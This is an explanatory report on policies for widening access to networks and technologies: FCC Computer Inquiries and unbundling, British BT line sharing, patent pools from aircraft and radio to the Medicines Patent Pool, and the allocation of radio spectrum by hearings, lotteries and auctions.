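The FCC's Computer I, which ended in 1971, tried to separate the computers that ran the network from those that processed customers' data. This became harder as the same machines began to do both jobs. Computer II, in 1980, separated services rather than machines. "Basic" service moved information from one point to another without changing it, and "enhanced" service did anything more, such as storing messages. The FCC left enhanced services unregulated, but the owner of the lines had to sell basic service to everyone on the same published terms. AT&T could sell enhanced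 services only through a separate subsidiary, which had to buy its lines on the same terms. Computer III, in 1986, let telephone companies drop the subsidiary if they followed rules on accounting and equal connection.

The FCC also excused data services from the per-minute access charges that long-distance companies paid. This mattered once people began to dial in to the internet. At 3 cents a minute, a household online for 30 hours a month would have cost its internet provider $54, while a subscription cost about $20.

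Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, concludes that the FCC certainly contributed to the internet's success, though it did not invent it. Cannon worked at the FCC, but *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026), a Brookings commentary, also credits equal access to telephone lines with helping the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, grow beyond a research experiment. It argues for similar openness in AI. The historical claim is plausible, since early internet providers needed little more than ordinary lines. But there is no comparison group for the internet, and the government also paid for much of its early development.

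### Renting out the network

The 1984 breakup of AT&T left the regional companies with a monopoly on local lines, which the Telecommunications Act of 1996 tried to end. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* (2002), described three ways a rival could enter the local market. The rival could build its own network and connect it to the existing one, buy the existing company's service wholesale and resell it, or rent pieces of the existing network (unbundling).

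The main pieces were the loop (the wire from a home to the local exchange), the switch that directed calls, and the trunks that carried calls between switches. Owners also had to rent out features such as caller ID, and to join the pieces for a rival that could not do so itself. A company with no network could therefore rent a complete package and sell telephone service under its own name.

Senator John Breaux, who backed the law, said it made companies let in competitors who would try to "beat your economic brains out". In return, a regional company that had opened its local network could apply to sell long-distance calls to its own customers, which the settlement that broke up Bell had forbidden.

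### Setting the rent

The FCC told states to base rents on forward-looking cost, which is what it would cost to provide the piece today using the most efficient technology available, with the exchanges in their existing locations. In the Supreme Court's example, a new loop costs $100 to build. Each year, interest at 10 percent comes to $10, wear and ageing to $9, and operation to $1, so the annual rent should be $20.

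If a customer pays $30 a year for service and a rival spends $6 of that on billing and other costs, the rival can afford to pay up to $24 for the loop.

| Rent | Owner, per loop | Rival, if it rents | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | Loses $6 | Gains $10 | The rival rents and never builds, and the owner avoids building new loops |
| $20 | Covers its costs | Gains $4 | The rival rents, and builds only where it can do so for less than $20 |
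| $28 | Gains $8 | Loses $4 | The rival stays out, or builds a second loop beside the first |

The right rent also changes as building costs change. If the price of building a loop falls from $100 to $60, the same formula gives a rent of about $12.50, and an owner who built at the old price no longer recovers its money. The Supreme Court upheld the formula anyway, noting that states could allow for this by letting owners write off equipment faster or earn a higher return. In practice, state officials usually heard each side's experts present conflicting models and took some numbers from each.

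### Ten years of litigation

The Act told the FCC to consider whether a rival would be "impaired" without a given piece of the network. In *Covad Communications Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the FCC's fourth attempt to define "impaired."

| FCC rule | When a rival was impaired | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Whenever its costs rose or its quality fell at all | The Supreme Court rejected it in 1999, partly because the FCC had ignored whether the rival could get the piece elsewhere |
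| 1999 | When its ability to offer service fell materially | The D.C. Circuit rejected it in 2002, because any new company faces some extra costs, even without a natural monopoly |
| 2003 | When barriers made entry uneconomic, which the FCC presumed nationwide unless a state found otherwise | The D.C. Circuit rejected much of it in 2004, asking which rival the FCC had in mind and holding that it could not leave the exceptions to states |
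| 2005 | When entry was uneconomic for a reasonably efficient rival, judged partly by local conditions | The D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2006 |

The 2005 rule ended network owners' duty to rent out switches for serving households and small businesses. Rivals had twelve months to stop using them, and during that time they paid a dollar more than the old rate for the package. Owners still had to rent out ordinary copper loops, but not higher-capacity loops in areas where rivals could plausibly build. For a line carrying 24 calls at once, the exemption covered areas served by an exchange with at least 60,000 business lines and at least four rivals that had brought in fibre.

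The FCC had already exempted most broadband from unbundling in 2003. Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm note *Federal Court Eviscerates TRO FCC's UNE Rules* (2004) reports that the court upheld this exemption, so owners did not have to share new fibre to homes or rent out the data-carrying part of a copper line on its own. The FCC said in a statement published by the trade news site Light Reading that it had limited unbundling to encourage both owners and rivals to invest.

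AT&T had relied on the rented package to sell local service, and in 2004 it stopped seeking new household customers. The American record may be better evidence of the effects of unstable rules than of sharing, since for nine years owners could not be sure what they would have to share, or rivals what they could rent.

### What British rivals did with BT's lines

Britain kept its sharing rules. BT, the former state monopoly, owned copper lines to 28 million premises. Rivals could sell broadband over those lines by reselling BT's service under their own brand. They could also install their own equipment in BT's exchanges, for about £100,000 each, and take over customers' lines.

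*Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) uses data on BT's 5,587 exchanges from the end of 2005 to the end of 2009. Over that time, the share where at least one rival had installed equipment rose from 12 to 36 percent. These were mostly large exchanges, so about 85 percent of lines could get a rival's service.

The study compared changes in broadband take-up at exchanges that rivals entered with changes at other exchanges. In the early years, entry raised the share of lines with broadband by about 2.5 percentage points. The gain then shrank, and by the end of 2009 take-up was, if anything, lower where rivals had entered. Rivals seem to have brought broadband sooner to people who would have got it anyway.

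The results for speed were different. Nardotto and colleagues analyzed about a million speed tests from 2009, adjusting for the customer's distance from the exchange and the time of day. They found that rivals with their own equipment were 18.6 percent faster than BT, and one of them, O2, was 66 percent faster. Rivals that only resold BT's service were about 17 percent slower. BT did not offer faster service where it faced rivals, so only customers who switched got the improvement.

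BT faced rivals at the comparison exchanges too, because companies could resell its service anywhere at regulated prices. The study therefore measures what rivals added by installing their own equipment, and a completely closed network might have done much worse. It also has no data on prices, so it would miss any saving to customers.

### Does sharing discourage building?

The main argument against sharing rules is that they can discourage risky investment. Suppose a new line costs $20 a year and is equally likely to earn $30 or $10. On average it breaks even, so a company may build it. Now suppose a regulator will let rivals rent the line at cost. If customers want the service, rivals rent the line and the owner earns $20. If they don't, nobody rents it and the owner earns $10. The average falls to $15, so the company does not build. A higher rent would solve the problem, but a regulator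 who sees only the lines that succeeded may not realise how risky they were.

The best-known evidence that sharing rules reduce investment comes from *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012), which covers more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European countries over ten years. Grajek and Röller scored each country by how many sharing rules it had. An increase about as large as Western Europe's between 1997 and 2002 left the former monopolies' networks 47 percent smaller in the long run than they would otherwise have been. Rivals' networks were 96 percent larger in total, although each rival invested less. Because the rivals had started small, their growth did not offset the former monopolies' losses. The net loss across the European Union was about €16.4 billion, or nearly 23 percent of the networks' total value.

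A simple comparison of the same data shows no significant effect of sharing rules. Grajek and Röller find a loss of investment only after they account for regulators responding to investment, which they do by isolating rule changes that came from national politics or neighbouring countries. This adjustment may well be right, since they also find that regulators opened access further where the former monopoly had built more, a response that could itself discourage building. But the estimate then rests on 110 observations and on the assumption that politics affected investment only through these rules. Deutsche Telekom, Germany's former monopoly, helped pay for the study. Grajek and Röller also stress that they measured investment and did not examine whether customers were better off.

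Supporters of sharing reply that rivals invest too. American rivals said they had spent $55 billion on new facilities between 1996 and 2000, and the incumbents did not dispute the figure before the Supreme Court. Those were boom years, though, and many of the new companies later went bankrupt.

Some supporters also expect rivals to rent first and build their own networks once they have customers. British rivals moved in that direction between 2005 and 2009, when resale fell from 41 to 15 percent of broadband lines and the share of lines running on rivals' own equipment rose from 2 to 38 percent. But they showed little sign of going on to lay their own lines to homes.

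Sharing rules probably reduce what owners spend on new lines but encourage rivals to improve existing ones. That tradeoff is good for an old copper network but worse for a network that nobody has built yet. Broadband take-up was about 2 percentage points higher throughout the period in British areas that also had a cable network, which never had to be shared, so a second network is worth having where someone will pay for it. The cable company had built its network in the 1990s to sell television, and extending it later cost too much.

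### When courts order sharing

A company can also ask a court for access. In 1912 the Supreme Court ruled on the Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis, a group of railways that controlled the practical ways for trains to cross the Mississippi there. The Court ordered the group to admit any other railway on fair terms and to serve non-members on equal terms, though it could have dissolved the group.

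The Otter Tail Power Company sold electricity to towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of them set up their own systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them power wholesale or to carry power from other suppliers. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that the company had illegally used its monopoly to block competition. Federal power regulators could still review the rates, so the courts did not have to set them.

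Trinko, a New York law firm that bought its local service from AT&T, sued Verizon, alleging that it mishandled rivals' orders to drive away their customers. Verizon had already paid penalties to the government and compensation to its rivals over the problem. The Supreme Court rejected the suit in January 2004, saying it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine. It said forced sharing may discourage investment and that courts are poorly placed to set prices and terms. It added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already order access. Otter Tail was already in the business of carrying power for others, whereas Verizon rented out pieces of its network only because the 1996 Act required it to.

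Two months later the D.C. Circuit threw out much of the FCC's third set of sharing rules, so the regulator's powers were shrinking just as rivals had lost most of their hope of help from antitrust courts.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat all traffic alike. Providers may not block or slow particular traffic or sell priority. The rules protect websites and applications that depend on the providers' lines, much as the Computer Inquiries protected data services.

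The FCC's power to impose strong rules on broadband depends on the service's legal category. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, traces the categories to the Computer Inquiries. The 1996 Act renamed "basic" service "telecommunications", which carries a duty to serve everyone fairly, and "enhanced" service "information", which does not. The FCC classified broadband as information in the early 2000s, as telecommunications in 2015, as information again in 2017, and as telecommunications again in 2024.

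On January 2, 2025, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled that broadband is an information service, so the FCC could not impose its 2024 net neutrality rules. The Supreme Court had decided six months earlier that judges should interpret unclear laws themselves, without deferring to agencies. Courts had upheld the FCC's rent formula in 2002 and its reduced sharing rules in 2006 largely because they deferred to the agency. An agency that wants to order sharing now needs much clearer instructions from Congress.

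### Why plugs were easier to share than lines

Simple interfaces were easy to police. For example, a registered telephone either worked in the socket or did not. But to switch a customer to a rented loop, the owner's staff had to process an order, move a wire at the exchange and later repair any faults. Each step gave the owner a chance to delay, and deliberate delay is hard to tell from incompetence.

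The product also has to change slowly enough for regulators to settle the rules. An ordinary telephone line changed little for decades, so a published electrical standard stayed useful. But local networks were moving from copper to fibre and from calls to data while the FCC was deciding what owners had to rent out, which raised new questions about what to share and at what price.

Sharing also works better when the owner does not compete with the companies that need its network. In 2005, after a series of disputes over discrimination, BT agreed to put its local network in a separate division, Openreach, and its leasing of lines to rivals in another. Nardotto and colleagues report no further claims of discrimination up to the time of their study. But BT still owned both divisions, and the Carterfone rules worked even though Bell made telephones. Separating the owner from the competing business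 probably matters most when sharing requires daily cooperation. American unbundling had a complicated interface, a changing product and owners who competed with the companies leasing their lines, so we cannot tell from its failure which of these did the most damage.

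## Do patent pools open a technology or close it?

A regulator can order the sole owner of a telephone network to share it. One order was also enough for the 1956 decree, because Bell owned the patents it opened. When several companies hold patents on the same machine, the usual remedy is a patent pool, in which they license their patents together for a single fee.

A patent pool can make a product cheaper, or it can protect a group of rivals from competition. The American government encouraged pools in aircraft and radio and tolerated many more in the 1930s. Most of the evidence on how these older pools affected invention is unfavourable. A modern pool for medicines in poorer countries did much better at spreading licences, though far fewer of those licences led to drugs on sale.

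### Why two royalties can cost more than one

Suppose a machine costs $40 to make and many firms compete to make it. Sixty thousand people would buy one at $40, and each extra dollar on the price loses 1,000 buyers. Every firm must use two patents to make the machine.

If one company owned both patents, it would earn the most by charging $30 a machine. The machine would sell for $70, and 30,000 people would buy it. If two companies own the patents, each sets the fee that earns it the most given what the other charges, and both end up charging $20. The price rises to $80, sales fall to 20,000, and the two owners together earn less than a single owner would. This happens because raising one owner's fee also reduces the other's income, and neither has a reason to take that loss into account.

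In 1838, the French economist Augustin Cournot showed that separate monopolists selling copper and zinc to brass makers would charge more in total than a single monopolist selling both. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro, 2001) applies the same reasoning to patents, where economists call the problem royalty stacking. It gets worse as the number of patent owners grows.

| Patents and owners | Total royalty | Price | Machines sold | Owners' total income |
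|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patents, both needed, separate owners | $40 | $80 | 20,000 | $800,000 |
| Five patents, all needed, separate owners | $50 | $90 | 10,000 | $500,000 |
| Any number of needed patents, in a pool | $30 | $70 | 30,000 | $900,000 |
| Two rival patents, separate owners | Near $0 | About $40 | About 60,000 | Near $0 |
| Two rival patents, in a pool | $30 | $70 | 30,000 | $900,000 |

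Patents are complements if a manufacturer needs all of them, and substitutes if each solves the same problem in a different way. Owners of substitutes undercut each other to win customers, so pooling their patents raises the price. In the example, the same $30 fee saves buyers $10 when the patents are complements and costs them $30 when they are substitutes.

It can be hard to tell whether a pool contains competing patents or patents that block each other. In the 1990s two companies that made lasers for eye surgery, Summit and VisX, pooled their patents and shared a fee every time a surgeon used either company's machine. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an antitrust regulator, accused them of pooling competing patents. The companies argued that each held patents that blocked the other. They settled with the FTC, and the pool dissolved.

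Regulators now use two main safeguards. The first is an independent expert who removes any patent that the standard does not require. The nine patent owners in a pool for the video standard MPEG-2 had agreed to this when the Justice Department approved the pool. The second safeguard lets members license their patents separately. If a pool of substitutes charges too much, a member can then undercut it, while separate licensing of complements would only bring back the stacked fees. In *Efficient Patent Pools*, Lerner and Tirole (2004) show in a general model that the freedom to license separately makes a difference only when the pool would otherwise do harm.

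The simple model may exaggerate royalty stacking. Llobet and Padilla (2022), in *Royalty Stacking and Validity Challenges*, argue that owners of strong patents have a reason to keep their fees low, because manufacturers are then more willing to challenge weak patents in court, which forces the owners of weak patents to lower their fees too. The model also assumes that patent owners do not make the product themselves, which was untrue of most early American pools. *Patent pools, vertical integration, and downstream competition* concludes that a pool can harm competition when a large share of manufacturers own patents in it.

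### The aircraft pool

The Wright brothers received a patent in 1906 on their method of controlling an aeroplane in flight. In August 1909 the Wrights sued a company founded by Glenn Curtiss, their main American rival, and in January 1910 Judge John Hazel ordered it to stop infringing. The order lasted only a few months, according to ABA Journal's *Wright Brothers Awarded Patent on Flying Machine*, but Hazel ruled for the Wrights again in 1913 and interpreted their patent broadly. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, Curtiss's company and Wright-Martin, the successor to the Wrights' company, both held patents that other manufacturers were likely to need. Wright-Martin was asking for 5 percent of the price of each aircraft and at least $10,000 a year.

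The government wanted thousands of aircraft. In March 1917 Congress had set aside $1 million to buy the basic patents or take them by legal force, and a federal advisory committee pressed the companies to share them. In July they agreed to a cross-licence, a contract letting each company use the others' patents, and set up the Manufacturers Aircraft Association to run it. Members paid $200 for each aircraft they built. Wright-Martin received $135 of this and Curtiss $40, up to $2 million each, and the association kept the rest. In October the Attorney General decided that the arrangement did not break antitrust law. The companies later halved the fee.

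Members kept sharing patents long after the Wright patent expired. The Justice Department sued in 1972, arguing that the agreement weakened competition in research, and a consent decree dissolved the association in 1975. Floyd Vaughan had made a similar criticism in 1956, writing that sharing every patent removed each member's incentive to work on basic inventions (quoted in Lampe and Moser 2013, *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*).

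The pool's defenders say it rescued an industry that patent disputes had paralysed. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, call this a myth that government officials created. In their 2014 summary for Oxford University Press, they report that the Wrights licensed their patent early and widely, and never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing after they won their case. Curtiss went on to build the country's leading aircraft business. According to *Patent Wars Sidebar*, from a website about the Wrights, Katznelson and Howells also found that production, patents and investment all rose in the years before 1917. They argue that the government, as the main buyer of aircraft, used the pool to get the patents cheaply. The Wright patent's owner ended up with a royalty of about 1 percent.

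Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015), a blog post written during a campaign for patent reform, argues against skeptics that the patent seriously held back aviation. American aviation had indeed fallen far behind Europe by 1917, according to the historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015). But European governments had been buying military aircraft for years while the American government bought very few, which explains the gap at least as well as the patents do.

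Output rose, but wartime orders from Europe might have raised it even more without the patents. Still, Katznelson and Howells seem to have the better case on the main point, since a patent that never shut down the largest manufacturer probably did not paralyse the industry. The pool looks more like a way to cut the government's costs in wartime.

### How the radio pool built RCA

In radio, the patents did block each other. The best vacuum tube of the time used one patent owned by the American branch of the British company Marconi and another owned by AT&T. A court ruled in 1916 that neither company could make the tube without the other's permission. During World War I, the Navy told manufacturers to use whatever patents they needed and promised to cover the legal costs.

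After the war, General Electric was about to sell powerful transmitters to Marconi. Naval officers did not want a British company to dominate long-distance radio, so they persuaded General Electric to help create an American one. General Electric bought out Marconi's American branch and turned it into the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919. RCA's rules limited foreign ownership to 20 percent.

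Over the next two years RCA and General Electric signed cross-licences with AT&T, Westinghouse and the United Fruit Company, which used radio to direct its banana ships. The pool contained about 2,000 patents. The members also divided the business. General Electric and Westinghouse made radio sets, RCA sold them, and AT&T kept most of the market for transmitters.

RCA's radio patent pool solved the problem of blocking patents only for its members. Other manufacturers had no secure right to make modern sets until RCA began to license the patents widely in 1927. RCA charged 7.5 percent of the selling price, with a minimum of $100,000 a year that shut out small companies. The licences also required manufacturers to fit RCA's tubes in new sets until a court stopped the practice.

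The Justice Department sued in 1930. Under a consent decree in November 1932, General Electric and Westinghouse gave up their shares in RCA, and the pool's members could license their patents to others. But RCA kept the right to license the pooled patents as a package, and by then it had its own factories. It remained the main licensor of radio patents until a second decree, in 1958, required it to license its existing radio and television patents free of charge.

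Consumers got access to radio sooner than rival manufacturers did. About 40 percent of American households had a radio by 1930, partly because many small companies ignored the patents. The Navy got the American radio company it wanted, one that foreigners could not control. That goal did not require opening the patent pool to other American companies.

### Did pools slow invention?

These histories cannot show what would have happened without the pools. Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser have made the most thorough attempt to estimate this.

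The first American patent pool, the Sewing Machine Combination, ran from 1856 to 1877 and included Singer and three other patent owners. A good sewing machine needed nine complementary patents, and the pool lowered the total fee for them, as theory predicts. But Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation*, found that patenting slowed while the pool lasted, especially among members. Gains in sewing speed, measured in stitches per minute, slowed too. Outside firms paid higher fees than members and were more likely to be sued, and new firms moved towards inferior machines that avoided the pool's patents.

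The first study covers one industry, and patenting can slow for many reasons, but the second covers 20 industries. The New Deal's recovery law of 1933 exempted most American industries from antitrust rules, and the government did not enforce those rules vigorously again until 1938. Companies formed pools for products such as hydraulic pumps, Phillips screws and furniture slip covers, with little scrutiny of which patents went into them.

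Lampe and Moser collected 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948. They compared 433 narrow technical fields that contained at least one pooled patent with 828 related fields that contained none. In the fields with pooled patents, applications fell from an average of 2.54 a year before the pool to 2.40 afterwards. In the related fields they rose from 2.70 to 2.94. Difference-in-differences gives

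(2.40 − 2.54) − (2.94 − 2.70) = −0.38

or about 15 percent of the average for the pooled fields. Their full estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between fields and for the year, is a drop of 14 percent for each patent in the pool. When they gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, the drop was 11 percent, so part of the decline was in less important patents.

Almost all of the decline came from 38 fields in which the pool combined patents from competing firms, where applications fell by 56 percent. There was no clear change in fields where all the pooled patents came from one company. This fits the theory about substitutes, since members had been competing to improve the same thing and then had less reason to. But 38 is a small number of fields, and they were unusually active, with 4.20 applications a year before the pool. Applications in some of them might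 have been about to fall anyway, though this is less likely because Lampe and Moser found no decline in pooled fields generally before the pools formed.

Outsiders made about 97 percent of the inventions, so most of the lost patents were theirs. Court records suggest that outsiders patented less because they now had to fight the whole pool in court. Two makers of slip covers, Surefit and Comfy, filed their first lawsuit nine days after they formed a pool, and had sued four competitors by 1941. Some pools also divided markets. The American company Bendix agreed not to sell carburettors in Europe, and in return four European firms agreed to stay out of the United States and Canada.

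In colour film, the delay is visible outside the patent records. Technicolor's cameras used three strips of film at once, which was costly. Technicolor and Kodak were each developing a cheaper single-strip film, but progress slowed after they pooled their patents in 1934. Kodak also promised not to process the wide version of that film commercially until 1945. Consent decrees opened both companies' patents in 1948 and 1950. Kodak introduced a single-strip film good enough for commercial film-makers in 1950, and an improved version that met the major Hollywood studios' standards in 1952. The share of American films in colour rose from 20 percent in 1950 to 58 percent in 1954. Competition from television probably also encouraged the studios to use colour. The number of patents in the film industry hardly fell under the pool.

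These pools formed without regulatory review, so the results are a poor guide to pools that a regulator has screened. The permissive period ended in 1945, when the Supreme Court ruled against a pool whose machines made 94 percent of American glass containers. Few new pools formed until the 1990s. Evidence on the newer ones is thin, and Lampe and Moser cite studies that point in both directions.

### A pool for medicines

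The Medicines Patent Pool was set up to widen access, and its members do not compete in the usual way with the firms it licenses. UNITAID, an international health agency, paid for most of its creation in 2010. The pool negotiates with drug companies for the right to license their patents in low- and middle-income countries, then offers licences to generic drug makers. It began with HIV and added hepatitis C and tuberculosis in 2015. More than 60 percent of its licences are royalty-free, and many of the others carry a royalty of about 5 percent of sales.

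*Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2020) covers 173 products in 129 countries between 2005 and 2018. When the Medicines Patent Pool gained the rights to a drug in a country, the chance that at least one generic company had a licence there rose from 11 to 84 percent. Drug companies might have given the pool only certain kinds of drug, so Galasso and Schankerman also compared these drugs with ones the pool had negotiated for and failed to get, and the result was similar.

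Far fewer drugs went on sale than were licensed. Outside the pool, 11 percent of cases had a licence and 62 percent of licences led to a launch, so a licensee sold the drug in about 7 percent of cases. Inside the pool, 84 percent had a licence but only 12 percent of licences led to a launch, so a licensee sold the drug in about 10 percent of cases. Each licence covers a long list of countries, and generic companies take the whole list but sell only where it is profitable. The original drug companies also withdrew from some countries faster than generic companies arrived. For the first four years, the chance that anyone was selling a given drug fell by about 5 percentage points.

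After that, the quantity sold was about 61 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Galasso and Schankerman estimate the benefit at $27 million or more, compared with running costs of $22.9 million over roughly the pool's first five years. They consider the benefit figure an extreme lower bound because their sales data cover only 32 countries and hardly any in sub-Saharan Africa, where the need for HIV drugs is greatest. The published version, *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2024), also reports a much larger effect on licensing than on sales.

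*Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool* (Wang 2019) used records of drug purchases, many of which international donors paid for. According to UMass Amherst, Wang's university, the paper found that adding a drug to the pool for a country raised the generic share of purchases there by about seven percentage points, and by more where the drug was under patent. Research on new uses of the drugs rose slightly, the opposite of what happened under the New Deal pools.

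The number of people receiving HIV treatment rose from 611,000 in 2000 to 21.7 million in 2017, according to *Patent pooling to increase access to essential medicines* (Burrone, Gotham and colleagues, 2019). The pool can account for only part of that increase, because it did not exist for the first ten years and donors paid for much of the treatment.

Royalty stacking seems to have had little to do with the pool's success. If it had, the pool should have helped most with combination pills, which can require licences from several companies. Galasso and Schankerman found no significant difference between the pool's effect on these and on single drugs, mainly because one company often held all the patents still in force. The pool mostly saved the cost of negotiating separately for many small markets. Licensing increased most in small countries outside sub-Saharan Africa, which had attracted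 few licences before.

Companies also decide what to put in the pool, and they often want to keep the larger markets in middle-income countries such as Brazil and China for themselves. Among countries within $500 of the World Bank's line between lower- and upper-middle income, the pool's licences covered 56 percent of drug and country combinations below the line and 18 percent of those above it.

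The World Health Organization's COVID-19 Technology Access Pool shows how little a voluntary pool can do when owners expect to earn more by staying out. It opened in May 2020 and asked companies to share patents, data and manufacturing knowledge. None of the companies behind the most widely used vaccines joined. Its first licence, from a Spanish public research institute for an antibody test, came in November 2021, after manufacturers had delivered billions of vaccine doses. The US National Institutes of Health added several early-stage technologies in 2022.

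In late 2021, Merck and Pfizer licensed their COVID-19 pills through the Medicines Patent Pool, which let them limit the countries the licences covered. Pfizer's licence covered 95 countries with about half the world's people, and left out most of the places where Pfizer could charge high prices.

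## Who gained access to the radio spectrum, and by what rules?

Governments control the radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carry wireless signals, and decide directly who may use it. To widen access to a patent or a telephone network, by contrast, a government must persuade, pay or force the owner to share it.

Governments limit who can use the radio spectrum because signals can interfere with each other. If two nearby stations transmit on the same frequency, a receiver between them picks up both and may not be able to separate them. Governments therefore issue licences, each for certain frequencies in a certain area. Engineers measure spectrum in megahertz (MHz), and a phone company with more of it can carry more calls and data from the same towers. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) handles licensing for everyone except federal agencies.

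Since 1912, American regulators have assigned rights to use the radio spectrum on a first-come, first-served basis, on the strength of applicants' arguments, by lottery and by auction.

### Free licences in the public interest

In the early 1920s, access to the radio spectrum was first come, first served. The Department of Commerce protected existing stations against newcomers until July 1926, when Secretary of Commerce Herbert Hoover announced that he would stop. In the confused seven months that followed, some stations went to court to defend their frequencies. The *Chicago Tribune* won a court order against a station that was encroaching on the signal of its station, WGN.

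In the Radio Act of 1927, Congress created a commission to give away licences to applicants who would serve the "public interest". The FCC replaced it in 1934. When several applicants wanted the same licence, regulators compared them at a hearing. Hearings were the only way to choose between them until the 1980s, and they mainly benefited stations that already had licences. According to Essential Scholars (2023), a series of introductions to economists' work, existing stations objected when newcomers applied, and regulators rarely approved the newcomers. The economist Harvey Levin estimated that about 80 percent of the profits of stations on the main television channels came simply from holding a scarce licence.

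Defenders of the hearings said that free licences made broadcasters trustees, who owed the public good programmes in return. But Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, points out that a government can write any duty it likes into a licence and then auction it, and that studies found the hearings did not produce the promised programmes. Hazlett thinks the system was a deliberate bargain in which broadcasters got protection from competitors, and politicians got quiet influence over stations that the First Amendment would not let them control openly. There is some evidence for this, since the senator who wrote the 1927 Act said that commercial broadcasters were the first to suggest the public interest standard. But the senator also wrote that Congress feared private ownership of the airwaves, which may have been a sincere motive.

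### Coase's proposal

Leo Herzel, a law student, suggested auctioning licences in 1951, and the economist Ronald Coase made the full case in 1959. He argued that regulators had confused two jobs, defining what each licence allows and deciding who should hold it. The first is needed to keep signals from colliding, but he thought prices could do the second, as they do for land. People were already buying and selling stations with their licences at market prices, but the money went to the first licence holder and not to the public.

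When the FCC invited Coase to present his idea, the first question was "Tell us, Professor, is this all a big joke?", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*. Presidents of both parties later asked for the power to charge for licences, but Congress refused until 1993.

### 400,000 lottery tickets

In the early 1980s the FCC had to award more than 1,400 licences for the first mobile phone networks, two in each of 734 local areas. It held hearings for the 30 areas it licensed first. Congress still wouldn't allow auctions, but it had permitted lotteries in 1981, and the FCC used them to award the other 1,408 licences between 1984 and 1989.

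Applicants had to show that they could build and run a telephone network, so "application mills" sold them the engineering and financial paperwork. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or about 280 for each licence. Hazlett estimates that applying wasted between $500 million and $1 billion.

The licence lottery mostly spread windfalls rather than access to the spectrum. A winner with no telephone business could sell the licence to a company that had one, and that company's customers gained nothing from the licence going to the winner first. An agency that gives away any scarce resource, such as AI computing time, is likely to face a similar rush of applicants.

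### Auctions

The FCC held its first auction in July 1994. Ten nationwide licences for paging and similar services sold for $617 million after 47 rounds of bidding. The FCC usually keeps all the licences open for bidding throughout an auction, so a company that is outbid on one can switch to another (Congressional Budget Office, *P.L. 119-21, Section 40002, Spectrum Auctions*, 2025).

The Treasury gained immediately from the auctions. Winning bids passed $20 billion by April 1996, although the FCC never collected some of that money. Phone customers gained too, mostly because the FCC was releasing far more spectrum. At first each local area had two mobile companies sharing 50 MHz. The FCC auctioned another 120 MHz in the mid-1990s, and by 2000 six national networks were competing. In a later paper, Hazlett estimated by rule of thumb that auctions had averted about $17 billion in welfare losses.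 Broadcasters kept their old advantage because Congress exempted television and radio stations from the auctions. Existing licensees of every kind could also renew without bidding.

### Licences for small firms

Congress worried that auctions would favour wealthy companies, so the 1993 law required the FCC to give small businesses, rural telephone companies, and businesses owned by women and members of minority groups a chance to take part. The FCC had planned special preferences for the last two groups, but it dropped them in 1995 after a Supreme Court ruling on race-based preferences.

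The FCC divided the 120 MHz into six blocks and reserved two of them, C and F, for smaller firms. The C block was the larger, with 30 MHz in each of 493 areas. The definition of "small" was generous. A bidder could have up to $125 million in yearly revenue and $500 million in assets, and larger companies could supply as much as 85 percent of its equity. Bidders with less than $40 million in revenue also got a 25 percent discount. *The FCC v. Powers of the Bankruptcy Courts*, from ABI, an association of bankruptcy professionals, reports that winners paid 10 percent in cash and the rest over ten years, at below-market interest.

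These terms encouraged firms to bid more than the licences were worth. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either $150 million or $50 million, with equal chances. A bidder paying cash should offer no more than $100 million. A bidder who pays 10 percent now and can default later loses only the deposit if things go badly. Ignoring interest, a bid of B dollars breaks even when

½ × (150 − B) = ½ × 0.1B

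which gives B of about $136 million. The bidder who is readiest to default therefore wins, and half the time it does default.

The winners of the C-block auction, which closed in May 1996, bid more than twice as much, even after the discounts, as the winners of similar unreserved licences had the year before. Most of them soon went bankrupt, including the largest, NextWave, which had won 63 licences for $4.74 billion.

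### Nearly ten years of idle airwaves

NextWave filed for bankruptcy in June 1998. In January 2000 the FCC declared that the company had lost its licences, and a year later the agency auctioned the spectrum again, along with another licensee's, for about $16.3 billion. But American bankruptcy law bars government agencies from revoking a licence solely because a bankrupt holder hasn't paid certain debts. A federal appeals court ruled for NextWave on that ground in June 2001, and the Supreme Court agreed in January 2003.

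NextWave and the FCC settled in 2004. RCR Wireless' *NextWave emerges from bankruptcy* reports that NextWave sold licences to Cingular and Verizon, two of the biggest carriers, and returned others to the FCC, which resold them for $2.25 billion.

By then some of the spectrum had lain unused for almost a decade. Musick's (2005) study for the Congressional Budget Office, *Small Bidders in License Auctions for Wireless Personal Communications Services*, measured the loss by multiplying each licence's megahertz by the number of people in its area. All the spectrum in the two large unreserved blocks was available for use within months of the auction. The licences that small firms in bankruptcy were contesting in court made up an eighth of the whole 120 MHz. Other C-block winners had returned licences covering a third of that block.

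Even the reserved licences that firms did use tended to end up with large companies. By autumn 2004, larger firms held well over half of the F-block coverage that small firms had won in 1996 and 1997. A firm could sell its licence without penalty after five years, and networks were cheaper to run on a large scale.

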